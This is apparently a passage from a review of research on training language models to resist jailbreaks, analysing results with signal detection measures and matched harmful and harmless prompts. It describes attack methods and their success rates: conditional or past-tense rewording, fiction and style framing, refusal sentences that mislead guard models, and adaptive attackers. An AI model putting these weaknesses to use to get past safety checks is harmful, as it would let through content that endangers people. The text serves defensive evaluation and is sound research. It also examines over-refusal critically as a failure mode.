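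Removing the critique reduced the improvement most where the attacks were least obvious. A model trained only on the verdict still achieved nearly all of the improvement on StrongREJECT's direct requests, but only about three fifths of it on WildJailbreak and a sixth on Fortress. Removing the verdict instead made almost no difference on WildJailbreak or Fortress. So learning to label answers seems to be enough for obvious harm, and the reasons help with disguised or specialised cases. This is what one would expect if the critiques taught the model something about harm. But a model trained on one-sentence verdicts also gets far less text to learn from and no practice in reasoning about safety, and the experiment does not separate these effects from the effect of the critiques' content.

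Zhang and colleagues also swapped the training data of the two smaller models, so that each learned from critiques of the other's answers. Attack success on WildJailbreak rose by six points in both cases, from 13.6% to 19.6% and from 21.6% to 27.6%. They take this as evidence that a model learns best from its own mistakes. But about five sixths of the improvement remained after the swap, so most of what the models learned did not depend on whose mistakes they had studied.

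To see how the training worked, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read the reasoning traces on WildJailbreak attacks and judge whether each one turned from the task to its risks. The untrained 14-billion-parameter model did this 16.0% of the time and the SInternal model 50.4%. When the untrained model did consider the risks, its response was always safe. In Queloz and Beckmann's terms, the training may have increased the hold of an understanding the model already had more than its depth. This evidence is only suggestive, because GPT-4o counted any recognition of risk, and almost every trace that ends in a refusal contains some. SInternal and STAR-1 gave nearly the same results for the 8-billion-parameter model, which considered the risks 36.8% of the time with SInternal and 35.2% with STAR-1, and responded safely 65.2% and 64.8% of the time.

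Good verification is neither necessary nor sufficient for resisting attacks. When the largest model was trained only with reinforcement learning, which rewarded safe answers and penalised refusals of harmless prompts, attack success fell to 4.4% on WildJailbreak and 12.2% on Fortress. Both figures are better than SInternal's, but the model's verification F1 score rose by only about two points. Meanwhile, an attack that supplies the model with reasoning in favour of complying still succeeded against the three SInternal models 90% to 94% of the time. Combining SInternal with reinforcement learning lowered this to between 38% and 64%, whereas reinforcement learning alone left it at 94% or more.

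Zhang and colleagues include one case that resembles the fraud-manual request. A user presents a dystopian screenplay, asks for a character's speech in praise of eating disorders and tells the model to override any resistance. The SInternal model's trace includes an explanation that such a speech could make dangerous behaviour seem normal to vulnerable people, which is a route to harm specific to this request. The AdvSafe student's opening about a "philosophical framing" contained no description of harm. The SInternal trace also includes a warning about "how-to" information disguised as fiction, which reads like a stock phrase from other cases because the user had asked for persuasion, not instructions.

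Even a student trained to judge answers could rely on a shortcut. If the safe answer to a harmful prompt is usually a refusal, a student can get most of those pairs right by calling refusals safe and helpful answers unsafe. This rule usually fails on the harmless prompts in SInternal's training data, because helpful answers to them are normally safe. But a student could still learn to apply the rule only when a prompt sounds dangerous. Such a student would misjudge the menacing monologue with no method in it, which is safe even though it helps with a dangerous-sounding request.

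## Telling harmful requests from harmless look-alikes

Under the earlier working definition, a model that understands a threat changes its verdict when the harm in a request changes, but not when only the wording does. A matched-pair test checks each condition separately, using a pair of requests that differ in only one respect.

The fraud-manual and fraudster-scene requests differ in wording as well as in harm, so they are an imperfect pair. A closer match for the fraud-manual request would keep the film, the consultant, the steps and the ban on disclaimers, but ask for a clever-sounding scheme that could never work.

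Attack success rate is usually an average over unrelated harmful prompts, so a low rate doesn't show whether a model gives the same verdict on different versions of one request. It also doesn't show whether the model can tell harmful requests from harmless look-alikes, because it leaves out harmless prompts.

### Discrimination and suspicion

A model may refuse more attacks because it has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it has become more likely to refuse any request. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations.

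Suppose that each request produces some amount of suspicion in the model, and that the model refuses when this exceeds a threshold λ. For harmless requests, suspicion follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For harmful requests, the distribution has the same spread and a mean of *d′*. If the model refuses a share *H* of the harmful requests and a share *F* of the harmless ones, then *H* = Φ(*d′* − λ) and *F* = Φ(−λ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *z* as the inverse of Φ, subtracting gives

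*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

The threshold drops out, so *d′* (pronounced "d-prime") measures discrimination alone. Researchers usually report the threshold as the response criterion,

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

which is the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the two distributions. A negative *c* means that the model leans towards refusing, and a positive *c* that it leans towards helping.

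Take a model that refuses 50% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and two ways in which training might change it:

| Model | Refuses harmful | Refuses harmless | Attack success | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% | 50% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| More suspicious | 95% | 64% | 5% | 1.29 | −1.00 |
| Better at discriminating | 95% | 10% | 5% | 2.93 | −0.18 |

Both kinds of training reduce attack success from 50% to 5%. The suspicious model has only lowered its threshold for treating a request as harmful, and is no better than before at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless look-alikes.

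The suspicious model also does worst when whole pairs are scored, although its *d′* matches that of the model before training, because a pair score depends on the threshold as well as on discrimination. If every harmful request has one harmless partner and the model must handle both correctly, the share of pairs it gets right lies between *H* − *F* and the smaller of *H* and 1 − *F*. That range is 40% to 50% for the original model, 31% to 36% for the suspicious model and 85% to 90% for the one that discriminates better.

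The formula for *d′* requires the two distributions to have the same spread. If they don't, *d′* can change when only the threshold moves. A safer method is to have the model rate each request on a scale, treat every point on the scale as a possible threshold, and plot *H* against *F* for each to get an ROC curve. The area under the curve is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for a model that separates the two kinds of request perfectly.

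### Which harmless requests to use

How well a model seems to tell harmful requests from harmless ones depends heavily on which harmless requests the test includes. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 harmful requests, 100 look-alikes on related subjects and 60 everyday requests. The table shows how often each model refused each type of request, and the *d′* and *c* calculated from its refusals of harmful requests and look-alikes.

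| Model | Harmful | Look-alikes | Everyday | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 99% | 35% | 0% | 2.7 | −0.97 |
| Apertus 8B | 94% | 20% | 1% | 2.4 | −0.36 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 90% | 10% | 0% | 2.6 | 0.00 |

Qwen and Gemma tell harmful requests from harmless look-alikes about equally well, and most of the difference between them is in their thresholds for refusing. Extreme percentages make *d′* unstable, though. If Qwen's 99% were 98%, its *d′* would be 2.4. On harmful requests alone, Qwen looks ten times safer than Gemma. The everyday requests would not have revealed any of these patterns, since all three models answered almost every one.

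XSTest includes both harmless prompts and unsafe ones with similar wording. OR-Bench is a much larger collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Researchers often report XSTest results separately from attack success, which makes it easy to miss how the two change together. The harmless variants in *STAR-1*, for example, reduced both needless refusals and safe answers to harmful prompts. If safe answers count as refusals, the rates given earlier imply a *d′* of 2.05 without the variants and 2.07 with them, while *c* rose from −0.53 to −0.26. So the variants seem to have made the models less inclined to refuse without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

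Combining results from different collections can also make a model look better than it is. For example, the largest SInternal model's combined results on XSTest and WildJailbreak would give a *d′* of about 3.5. But XSTest's prompts are short and plain, while WildJailbreak's are mostly long and disguised, so a model could separate the two sets partly by style rather than by harm.

### The same request in different grammar

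For their main experiment, Klerings and colleagues rewrote the harmful requests and their look-alikes, all of which were commands, in seven other grammatical forms, including statements, past-tense questions and conditional sentences. They gave each harmful version to 16 openly available models ten times and counted an attack as successful if any of the ten answers was harmful. Every model did worst on conditional sentences, with attack success 15 to 71 percentage points higher than for commands.

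Some of that increase comes from taking the worst of ten answers. For Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters, the increase was 60 points with ten answers and 24 with one. But changing the grammar without changing the request should make no difference, so even 24 points is a clear failure on the wording half of a matched-pair test.

For this small model, Klerings and colleagues also report how often it refused the look-alikes in each form, so we can compare its discrimination and threshold. The *d′* and *c* figures below include a standard correction that adds half a refusal to each count, because a rate of exactly 100% would make *d′* infinite.

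| Form of the request | Refuses harmful | Refuses look-alikes | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 100% | 25% | 3.2 | −0.96 |
| Statement | 98% | 30% | 2.5 | −0.72 |
| Passive question | 90% | 8% | 2.6 | 0.06 |
| Past-tense question | 83% | 17% | 1.9 | 0.00 |
| Conditional | 76% | 8% | 2.1 | 0.34 |
| Conditional, with a command feature strengthened | 100% | about 68% | 2.1 | −1.52 |

When requests were phrased as conditional sentences instead of commands, the model refused fewer harmful requests and fewer look-alikes, so part of the effect was a change in its threshold for refusing. The model also seems to have become worse at telling the two apart. But with 100 prompts of each kind, an estimate of *d′*, which measures this ability, could easily be off by 0.4, and the estimate for commands by much more.

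For the last row, Klerings and colleagues strengthened a feature inside the model associated with commands, without changing the text of the requests. The model then refused every harmful conditional request that it had previously answered, which cut attack success from 24% to zero. But it also refused about two thirds of the look-alikes it had previously answered, and *d′* barely changed. This closely matches the worked example of the suspicious model. The model refused more because it treated the requests more like commands, which has nothing to do with whether they were harmful.

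They also used a probe to test whether the models still registered the harm. They trained it only on commands, and it correctly classified about 70% of new prompts in each grammatical form as harmful or harmless. They conclude that the models recognise harm however a request is phrased, and that their refusals fail for another reason. But guessing would be right half the time, and Gemma-2 9B's refusals distinguished harmful commands from harmless ones with about 90% accuracy. The probe evidently misses much of the information that models use, so its steady accuracy doesn't show that all of that information survives a change of grammar.

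The cause probably lies in the training data. In three public collections used to train models to follow instructions, 59% to 87% of prompts ended in a command, depending on the collection and the stage of training. To test this, Klerings and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from its base version. Conditional attacks succeeded 85% of the time over ten tries when the safety examples were all commands, but only 8% when the examples used mixed grammar. However, the success rate of plain commands rose from 0% to 23% with the mixed examples.

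That is good evidence that the choice of examples made refusal depend on grammar, but weaker evidence that mixing the grammar helped the models tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers report that the retrained models kept their general knowledge and arithmetic, but give no refusal rates for harmless look-alikes, so some of the improvement could come from the models refusing more often in general.

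### Lists, poems and other styles

Instructions about format can have a similar effect. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) split each of 2,134 harmful requests into a style and a subject. In the harmless request "create a list of healthy snacks", for example, the style is "create a list of" and the subject is "healthy snacks". They gave 36 models each request with and without its style, and attacks succeeded more often with the style on 32 of the models.

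Adding "create a list of" to a bare subject such as "healthy snacks" can change what the user is asking for as well as how they ask, so the two prompts aren't a clean matched pair. The bare subject isn't a request, and a model given only a dangerous subject might describe it in general terms or ask what the user wants. Xiao and colleagues found the same effect in a separate experiment with styles they added themselves, but the ambiguity remains if the comparison is still with a bare subject.

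Their training experiment is more convincing. They fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 harmless instructions, written in one of several styles, and tested it on harmful requests in matching and different styles. A model trained on harmless requests for lists became much more likely to answer harmful requests for lists, and the same was true of poems. It made little difference whether the style came at the start or the end. Adding a few safety examples in the same style largely prevented the effect.

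The models seem to have learned to treat a style as a sign of harmlessness because they had seen it only in harmless requests. AdvSafe could teach the opposite, that fiction is a sign of harm, because every story and role-play in its training data hides an attack. Xiao and colleagues' safety tests used only harmful requests, so they don't show how much of the change came from the threshold and how much from discrimination.

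### Refusals that hide harmful answers

The same kind of test works for guard models such as Llama Guard, which are classifiers that developers place alongside a language model to flag harmful prompts and replies. If a guard model judges an answer by its content, adding a sentence of refusal to a harmful answer should not change the verdict, because the harmful content is still there.

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) first looked for a reason guards might get this wrong. One widely used training set, WildGuardMix, contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled "unharmful". In another, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. A guard trained on either set could do very well by treating any refusal as safe.

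They then added each of three refusal sentences separately to the beginning of harmful answers and counted how often at least one changed a guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they did the same with three sentences that weren't refusals, such as a remark about the capital of France.

| Guard | Training data | Writes out reasoning | Changed by a refusal | Changed by a control |
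|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | No | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | Yes | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | Yes | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | No | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Reasoning 4B | Based on Aegis2 | Yes | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The Aegis2 data includes 5,200 extra safe answers that do more than refuse, such as by explaining a danger or suggesting an alternative. The two guards trained on this data hardly reacted to the refusals. The GuardReasoner models write out their reasoning but were still vulnerable, whereas the larger Nemotron guard was not vulnerable even without written reasoning. A guard's training examples may therefore matter more than whether it gives reasons, but five guards with different base models are too few to establish this.

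WildGuard seems to respond to the meaning of a refusal as well as to its words. A fragment of the refusal sentence that refused nothing changed no verdicts, while a complete refusal changed 21% of them and a refusal with an apology changed 38%. A guard can therefore rely on a fairly abstract feature and still be using a shortcut, because an answer can contain a refusal and still contain something harmful.

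Feng and colleagues could also remove much of the shortcut by switching off a small set of components inside seven guards. Refusal sentences then changed 3.4% of verdicts on average, down from 16.4%, and the guards could still recognise genuine refusals. Some guards also flagged more answers as harmful. The smaller LlamaGuard3 model caught 77% of harmful answers, up from 64%, but judging by its reported F1 scores, the share of its alarms that were correct fell from about 70% to 56%. For WildGuard, that share fell only from about 87% to 81%, while the share of verdicts changed by refusal sentences fell from 37.7% to 2.9%, so a greater tendency to flag answers is unlikely to explain most of WildGuard's improvement.

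### People who learn how manipulation works

Psychologists have argued for several years over the same problem in people. In the online game *Bad News*, which takes about 15 minutes, players run a fake-news site and practise six manipulation techniques, such as impersonation and conspiracy theories. Its designers compare it to a vaccine because a weak dose of misinformation is supposed to build resistance to the real thing. In early studies, players rated fake news as less reliable after the game, which the researchers took as a sign that players had become better at spotting it.

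Players might also have rated true news as less reliable. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five papers on *Bad News* and a similar game about COVID-19, *Go Viral!*, using ROC curves. Discrimination improved by 0.17 standard deviations in the groups that played these games and by 0.09 in the control groups, which played *Tetris* or nothing. The difference was not statistically significant. The tendency to call news fake, whether or not it was, rose by 0.57 in the first set of groups and 0.16 in the second, and that difference was significant. (They treat true news as the signal, so they call this shift "conservative". For a model that refuses requests, it corresponds to a lower threshold for refusing.)

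In one experiment, the area under the curve was 0.88 both before and after *Bad News*, but players became far more suspicious. The largest study, with 13,564 players, found better discrimination, with the area rising from 0.88 to 0.91. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to the choice of headlines. The true ones were so well known that players were very unlikely to doubt them, so greater suspicion mainly affected judgments of the fake ones.

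In a later paper, Higham and others explain why simply comparing average ratings can mislead. The same problem arises with refusals. If a model with a *d′* of 2 lowers its threshold by one standard deviation, from 2.5 to 1.5, it refuses 69% of harmful requests, up from 31%, and 7% of harmless ones, up from 1%. The increase is 38 points for harmful requests and 6 for harmless ones, which could be mistaken for better discrimination even though only the threshold has changed.

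The reanalysis doesn't rule out that the games improve discrimination. Its test statistic implies that the extra improvement from playing could be between about −0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations, a range that includes a useful benefit. Later studies have had mixed results.

In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023), Graham, Skov and colleagues had four student teams repeat an early experiment on 353 people in total, using more true posts. Playing *Bad News* lowered belief in false posts by 0.58 standard deviations and in true ones by 0.51, and did not make people better at telling them apart. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham followed up an Indian study that had found a clear improvement of 0.45. Every participant in that study saw the same set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, so the second set may just have been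 easier. When they varied the order of the sets among 150 people, they found no significant improvement. However, each test contained only two true headlines, so it was a rough measure of trust in true news.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) give the strongest reply in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious in general. The psychologist Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds this fairly persuasive but notes that all 33 experiments come from the proponents' own research group. If the group's fake headlines were unrealistically easy to recognise, combining many such experiments wouldn't correct the error. He also points to an independent 2024 study that found more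 scepticism but no better discrimination.

Lessons in manipulation can probably improve discrimination, but probably not reliably, and the result may depend on what the lessons include. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) added a short exercise after the game that had players rate true and false items and told them whether they were right. This improved discrimination, and in the experiments that ran inside the games, it did so mainly by making players more accurate about real news. The benefit could be small. In the largest of these experiments, with 2,558 players, Seabrooke and colleagues list a gain in discrimination of 0.06 standard deviations with the exercise and a loss of 0.05 without it. Suspicion also increased less with the exercise, by 0.16 compared with 0.35.

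Fifteen minutes of play is very different from fine-tuning, and the players could already tell most fake news from true news before they started. But AdvSafe's training includes no harmless look-alikes, so it resembles the game without the exercise. Training closer to the exercise would show the student both members of each matched pair and explain why one is harmful and the other is not. *STAR-1*'s harmless variants came close to this but seem to have moved only the threshold. A tester would therefore still need to measure refusals of new attacks and new look-alikes before and after training.

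## Defence against unfamiliar attacks

Few papers on safety reasoning test models on matched pairs. Most test them on attacks that the training data did not include, and argue roughly as follows:

1. The training data contained no attacks of a certain kind.
2. Only a model that grasps how those attacks hide a harmful request would resist them.
3. The trained model resists them.
4. Therefore the trained model grasps how those attacks work.

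The conclusion follows from the premises, and success of this kind does count against verbatim recall. But all three premises are open to doubt.

### Overlap and suspicion

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) make this argument for their method, Rational, in *Safety is Not Only About Refusal*. They had a Llama model respond to 3,465 attacks, which used 11 strategies such as role play, slang and appeals to experts. Each response analysed intent, ethics and likely impact, then refused. The training data also included 200 plainly unsafe questions and 250 harmless ones that sound unsafe, with reasons for answering the harmless ones. On HarmBench, several kinds of attack had succeeded against the original Mistral model 29% to 66% of the time, but after training none exceeded 4%. Attacks that use optimised strings or assign the model a persona never succeeded, and the researchers stress that the training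 data contained neither.

The first premise is doubtful here, because role play was one of the 11 training strategies and assigning a persona is much the same. Such overlap is common. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) sorts attacks into five kinds by mechanism and notes that real attacks often combine several. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) uses only two categories: attacks that set safety against another goal, such as following instructions, and attacks that use a type of input common in pretraining but rare in safety training. An attack with a new name may therefore exploit a weakness that the training already covered.

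The student can also learn about an attack in other ways. The survey reports that some jailbreak templates stayed online for more than 240 days, so later models may have been trained on them and on discussions of how they work. Mistral may also have picked up some caution from its teacher, because the Llama model that wrote Rational's analyses had already been through Meta's safety training.

A detector can pass a test on unfamiliar attacks without explaining anything. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) studies a related problem, attacks that get a model to reveal its hidden instructions. Its detector was trained on three of four attack families and tested on the fourth. On average it caught 99.98% of the unfamiliar attacks, with no false alarms. This shows how much attack families can have in common, though jailbreak families may well differ more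 than these do.

The second premise fails if a model can resist new attacks just by being more suspicious, and Rational's own results suggest that it can. Zhang and colleagues trained another version of Mistral without the harmless questions, so it never saw a suspicious prompt that turned out to be harmless. No attack succeeded against it more than 1% of the time. The paper presents the similar results of the two versions as a sign that Rational "does not memorize rejection patterns". The similarity doesn't seem to support this, since a model trained only to reject prompts did just as well.

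Even the full version made the models comply less often with harmless requests that resemble ones they should decline. Llama's compliance rate fell from 86.0% to 74.1% and Mistral's from 87.1% to 71.7%. A lower threshold for refusing would produce this pattern, and without *d′* for attacks and harmless requests of the same style, we can't tell how much of the improvement is due to anything else.

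Some defences against unfamiliar attacks don't use explanations. *Steering Beyond the Support* simulates the internal activations of a jailbroken model and trains against them, without any information about attack strategies. Such a defence may still rely on an understanding of harm that the model already has. But if it works, a model's resistance to new attacks doesn't show that it was given explanations of them.

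### Safety Reasoning with Guidelines

In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue more cautiously that their models already had enough knowledge to handle new attacks, and that reasoning helped them use it. They don't claim that explanations taught the models about those attacks.

Their evidence for the first part is the sampling experiment described earlier. The pattern also held for a refusal-trained model with 70 billion parameters. Four unfamiliar kinds of attack succeeded 40% to 94.5% of the time when the model gave one answer, but 13% to 35% of the time when only the safest of 128 answers was counted. But an attacker can also try repeatedly and needs only one unsafe answer. If a model answers safely 90% of the time, eight independent tries will produce at least one unsafe answer about 57% of the time.

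To explain why refusal training failed to bring out these safe answers, Wang and colleagues borrow a result from domain adaptation, the study of how models trained on one kind of data perform on another:

ε_test ≤ ε_train + *d*(*p*_train, *p*_test) + λ

Here ε is the error rate, in this case the attack success rate. The distance *d* measures how differently the model represents the training and test prompts, and λ is error the model can't avoid. Refusal training made ε_train small, so if the error on new attacks is high, at least one of the other terms must be large.

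Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in *d*. They projected the models' internal activations onto a two-dimensional plot. In the refusal-trained model, plain harmful requests formed a group well apart from ordinary requests, but the unfamiliar attacks were mixed in with the ordinary ones. They concluded that the model had learned a shortcut that worked only for plain requests.

That is plausible, but the plots show only that the model represented disguised requests much like harmless ones, not which features it used as a shortcut. Wang and colleagues also judged *d* by eye instead of calculating it. The attacks were clearly separate in two comparison models, but those models started from a version of Llama that Meta had already trained for safety, so their training method may not fully explain the separation.

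Safety Reasoning with Guidelines, or SRG, replaces the bare refusals with reasoning. GPT-4o, the teacher, receives a plain harmful request together with guidelines that tell it to:

- work through the request in steps and consider several approaches;
- reflect on its reasoning and give it a safety score between 0 and 1;
- take that score into account in the final answer.

Two other models discard any response that ignores the guidelines or fails to refuse. The student then trains on the remaining traces and refusals without seeing the guidelines.

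The table compares attack success against models that trained on the same 5,000 harmful requests with refusals alone or with SRG.

| Kind of attack | Test prompts | Refusals, 8 billion parameters | SRG, 8 billion | Refusals, 70 billion | SRG, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain requests) | 200 | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Jailbreaks written by users | 200 | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
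| Pretended cipher | 200 | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Request put in the past tense | 100 | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasion | 50 | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |

Explanations of disguises can't account for these large improvements, because the training requests were plain and the guidelines mentioned no disguises. This fits Wang and colleagues' view that reasoning draws out existing knowledge. It also fits AdvSafe's results, where traces about plain requests produced about three quarters of the full reduction in attack success.

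Wang and colleagues also added the guidelines one at a time, using a smaller training set. Reasoning in steps alone cut the success rate of the pretended cipher from 50% to 2.5%. It made little difference against jailbreaks written by users, which succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 31.5% for refusals alone. Adding reflection and a score lowered this to 11%, and telling the teacher to base its answer on the score lowered it to 4.5%. In one example, the model that only reasoned in steps described a request as illegal and harmful and then fulfilled it. For these jailbreaks, SRG seems to have helped mainly by connecting the model's judgment to its answer.

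The results look weaker when the starting model is already fairly safe. Before SRG training, Meta's own instruction-trained version of Llama 3 complied with only 2% of the user-written jailbreaks and none of the ciphers. SRG training reduced the success rate of persuasion attacks from 32% to 26%, a difference of three prompts out of 50. Two earlier defences that alter a model's internal representations, and teach no explanations, reduced that rate to 4% and 2%.

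In another test, an attacking language model revised its prompts over about 60 attempts per request. It succeeded for 68% of requests against the smaller SRG model and 58% against the larger one. Wang and colleagues noticed that most successful prompts set up a virtual role or scenario. They then put one sentence before each query telling the model to watch for safety problems even in virtual situations, and attack success fell to 14% and 4%, respectively.

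The sentence is a general warning about fiction and doesn't explain how any attack works, yet it did more against this attacker than SRG had. The same warning hardly helped the refusal-trained models, whose rates stayed at 96% in one case and fell from 94% to 84% in the other, so SRG had evidently made its models better at applying a warning. But a model with this warning might also refuse the fraudster-scene request. The first version of the paper tested helpfulness only on coding, mathematics and tool use, which would not reveal such a refusal.

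### Short reasoning and complicated prompts

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, offer a reason why models that reason about safety still fail on elaborate attacks: the more material surrounds a harmful request, the more safety reasoning the model needs. They prove this for a simplified model in which a prompt *x*₀ is the average of one harmful concept *c*₀ and *k* harmless ones:

*x*₀ = (*c*₀ + *c*₁ + … + *c*ₖ)/(*k* + 1)

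The harmful concept makes up only 1/(*k* + 1) of the prompt. Roughly speaking, each statement about harm in the trace pushes the model towards refusing by an amount proportional to 1/(*k* + 1). If refusal takes a total push of τ, the trace needs about τ(*k* + 1) such statements, which grows linearly with *k*.

The theorem treats safety statements as interchangeable, which seems wrong for real reasoning. One accurate sentence, such as "this monologue would teach a working method of fraud", might be enough to make a model refuse, however long the screenplay around it. If the theorem did describe real models, it would suggest that producing enough safety statements matters more than identifying the threat correctly.

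Wei and colleagues also measured how much of a small Qwen model's reasoning concerned safety, using attacks at three levels of complexity.

| Complexity | Average tokens in trace | Safety share, refused | Safety share, attack succeeded | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 371 | 55.1% | 27.2% | 9% |
| Medium | 712 | 41.9% | 18.7% | 36% |
| High | 1,096 | 24.8% | 6.4% | 58% |

The share of safety reasoning falls as attacks become more complex, mostly because the traces get longer. Assuming refusals had traces of average length, they contained about 204, 298 and 272 tokens of safety reasoning, so the amount did not keep growing with complexity as the theorem would suggest. It is also unclear whether safety reasoning leads to refusal or the reverse, since a model already heading towards a refusal is more likely to write about safety, while one that is complying will use its trace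 for the task.

The RAPO training method first teaches a model to begin each trace with a paragraph about safety, whether the prompt is harmful or harmless. It then uses reinforcement learning with two rewards. One depends on whether the safety paragraph is detailed enough for the prompt's complexity, and the other on whether the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones.

Wei and colleagues tested the rewards separately and together on the small Qwen model. After the first stage of training, 36.1% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded. Adding the reward for adequate reasoning lowered this only to 34.4%, while adding the reward for correct answers lowered it to 22.3%. With both, it fell to 15.8%. More thorough safety reasoning seems to help, but mainly when training also rewards the right decision.

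RAPO's best headline result, a fall from 68.7% to 5.6% on WildJailbreak for a small DeepSeek model, is weak evidence of defence against unfamiliar attacks, because the project that produced WildJailbreak also supplied 300 of the prompts for reinforcement learning. RAPO did keep over-refusal fairly low, with compliance on XSTest falling by 2 to 9 percentage points across three models.

### What remains of the base model

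*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* examines how much of a student model's original behaviour survives training on a teacher model's safety reasoning. It pairs seven teachers with six students. Larger teachers gave safer answers, but their students were not reliably safer, so a teacher's resistance to attacks does not automatically pass to the student.

In the paper, each student answered every harmful prompt eight times. Many prompts that had initially produced an unsafe answer produced safe ones more than half the time. Answering safely more than half the time is a much stricter standard than giving one safe answer in 64, so it is better evidence that the students could handle those prompts but did so inconsistently.

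The unsafe answers also resembled what the student would have written before training. To measure this, the paper compares the next-word probabilities of the trained student, *p*, with those of its base model, *q*, and averages the difference over the *L* tokens *t* of the prompt and answer:

(1/*L*) Σₗ KL(*p*(· | *t*₍<ₗ₎) ‖ *q*(· | *t*₍<ₗ₎))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the student's and the base model's predictions, which is zero when they are identical, was lower for unsafe answers than for safe ones. The two models' internal activations at the last token were also more alike for unsafe answers. Choosing the answer, out of eight, whose activations least resembled the base model's cut attack success by 28% to 35% compared with taking a single answer. This method still worked after reinforcement learning. Choosing the answer in which the student was most confident raised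 attack success by 46% to 87% before reinforcement learning.

The paper attributes the unsafe behaviour to the base model, which is reasonable but close to true by definition. Training taught the students to reason about policies and refuse, which their base models rarely did, so any answer that departs from the training will tend to look more like the base model's. The confidence result is more troubling, because a student that understood a threat and failed only by accident should not be most confident when it fails.

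After the safety training, the success rate of an attacker that revised its prompts over several turns fell from 88% to 68% against a 1-billion-parameter Llama student and from 68% to 18% against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. Choosing among eight answers had helped considerably on fixed prompts, but against this attacker it lowered the Llama rate only to 66% and left the Qwen rate at 18%.

### Four tests of increasing strength

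Tests of unfamiliar attacks differ in which explanations they leave open.

| Test | What a good result helps to rule out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| New wording of familiar attacks | Verbatim recall | Cues typical of those attacks |
| Attack families left out of training | Cues found in only one family | Overlap between families, or knowledge from pretraining or the teacher |
| Families discovered after the data was collected | Earlier exposure to the attack | Broad suspicion, or a wide set of cues |
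| Attackers who adapt to the trained model | Cues that an attacker can find and avoid | Refusing nearly everything |

Rational's results on new prompts that used its 11 training strategies belong in the first row. Such tests can include many prompts but little variety. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports that one public collection had hundreds of prompts for a single attack, but they all contained the same underlying request and differed mainly in the string added to it. A model could pass them all by recognising that request.

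Results on a left-out attack family depend on which family is left out. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one family succeeded only 3% of the time against a guard, which made the guard look like the best safeguard available. A second family succeeded against the guard about 19% of the time, despite trying a median of 24 candidate prompts per request to the first family's 720. Against a prompt designed to encourage refusal, the first family succeeded 75% of the time and the second 7%. Testers should therefore leave out each family in turn.

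Attacks discovered later are stronger evidence because they could not have influenced the original training text or the researchers' design choices. The nearest example in these studies is the past-tense attack that Wang and colleagues used. Its discoverers described it in July 2024, the month Meta released the Llama 3.1 models later trained with SRG, so the models' original training text probably didn't mention it. SRG reduced the attack's success rate from 50% to 17% and from 40% to 19%, which is perhaps the best evidence here that reasoning helps against new attacks. However, the original training text surely included many questions about past crimes, and a question about how swindlers used to work is often just a question about history.

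A benchmark can also keep its attacks unfamiliar by withholding their details. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes its attacks only in general terms, partly so that developers can't tailor their models to the test.

Attackers who adapt are usually the hardest test of a defence. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each defended model. Against an undefended reasoning model, fixed attacks succeeded 30% of the time and the adaptive attacker 97%. Against a model defended with BCT, the success rate rose from 0% with fixed attacks to 15.3% with the adaptive attacker. Most of those successes came on the 15 requests the attacker had practised on, where it succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 6% on 85 new requests.

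RAPO shows a similar gap. Plain requests from one collection never succeeded against its small Qwen model, but two automated attackers succeeded on 17% and 19% of the same requests. AdvSafe's near-zero attack success rates came from prompts that nobody had adapted to the trained student. An "adaptive" attacker can also be quite weak, since the model that attacked RAPO had only 1.7 billion parameters. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, people who attacked over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had kept the success rates of automated attacks in single digits.

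Yet a model can pass even an adaptive test without explanation training. Activation consistency training, the main defence in the paper on adaptive attackers, works on a model's internal activations and involves no analysis of threats. The adaptive attacker failed on all 100 requests against the reasoning model with this defence.

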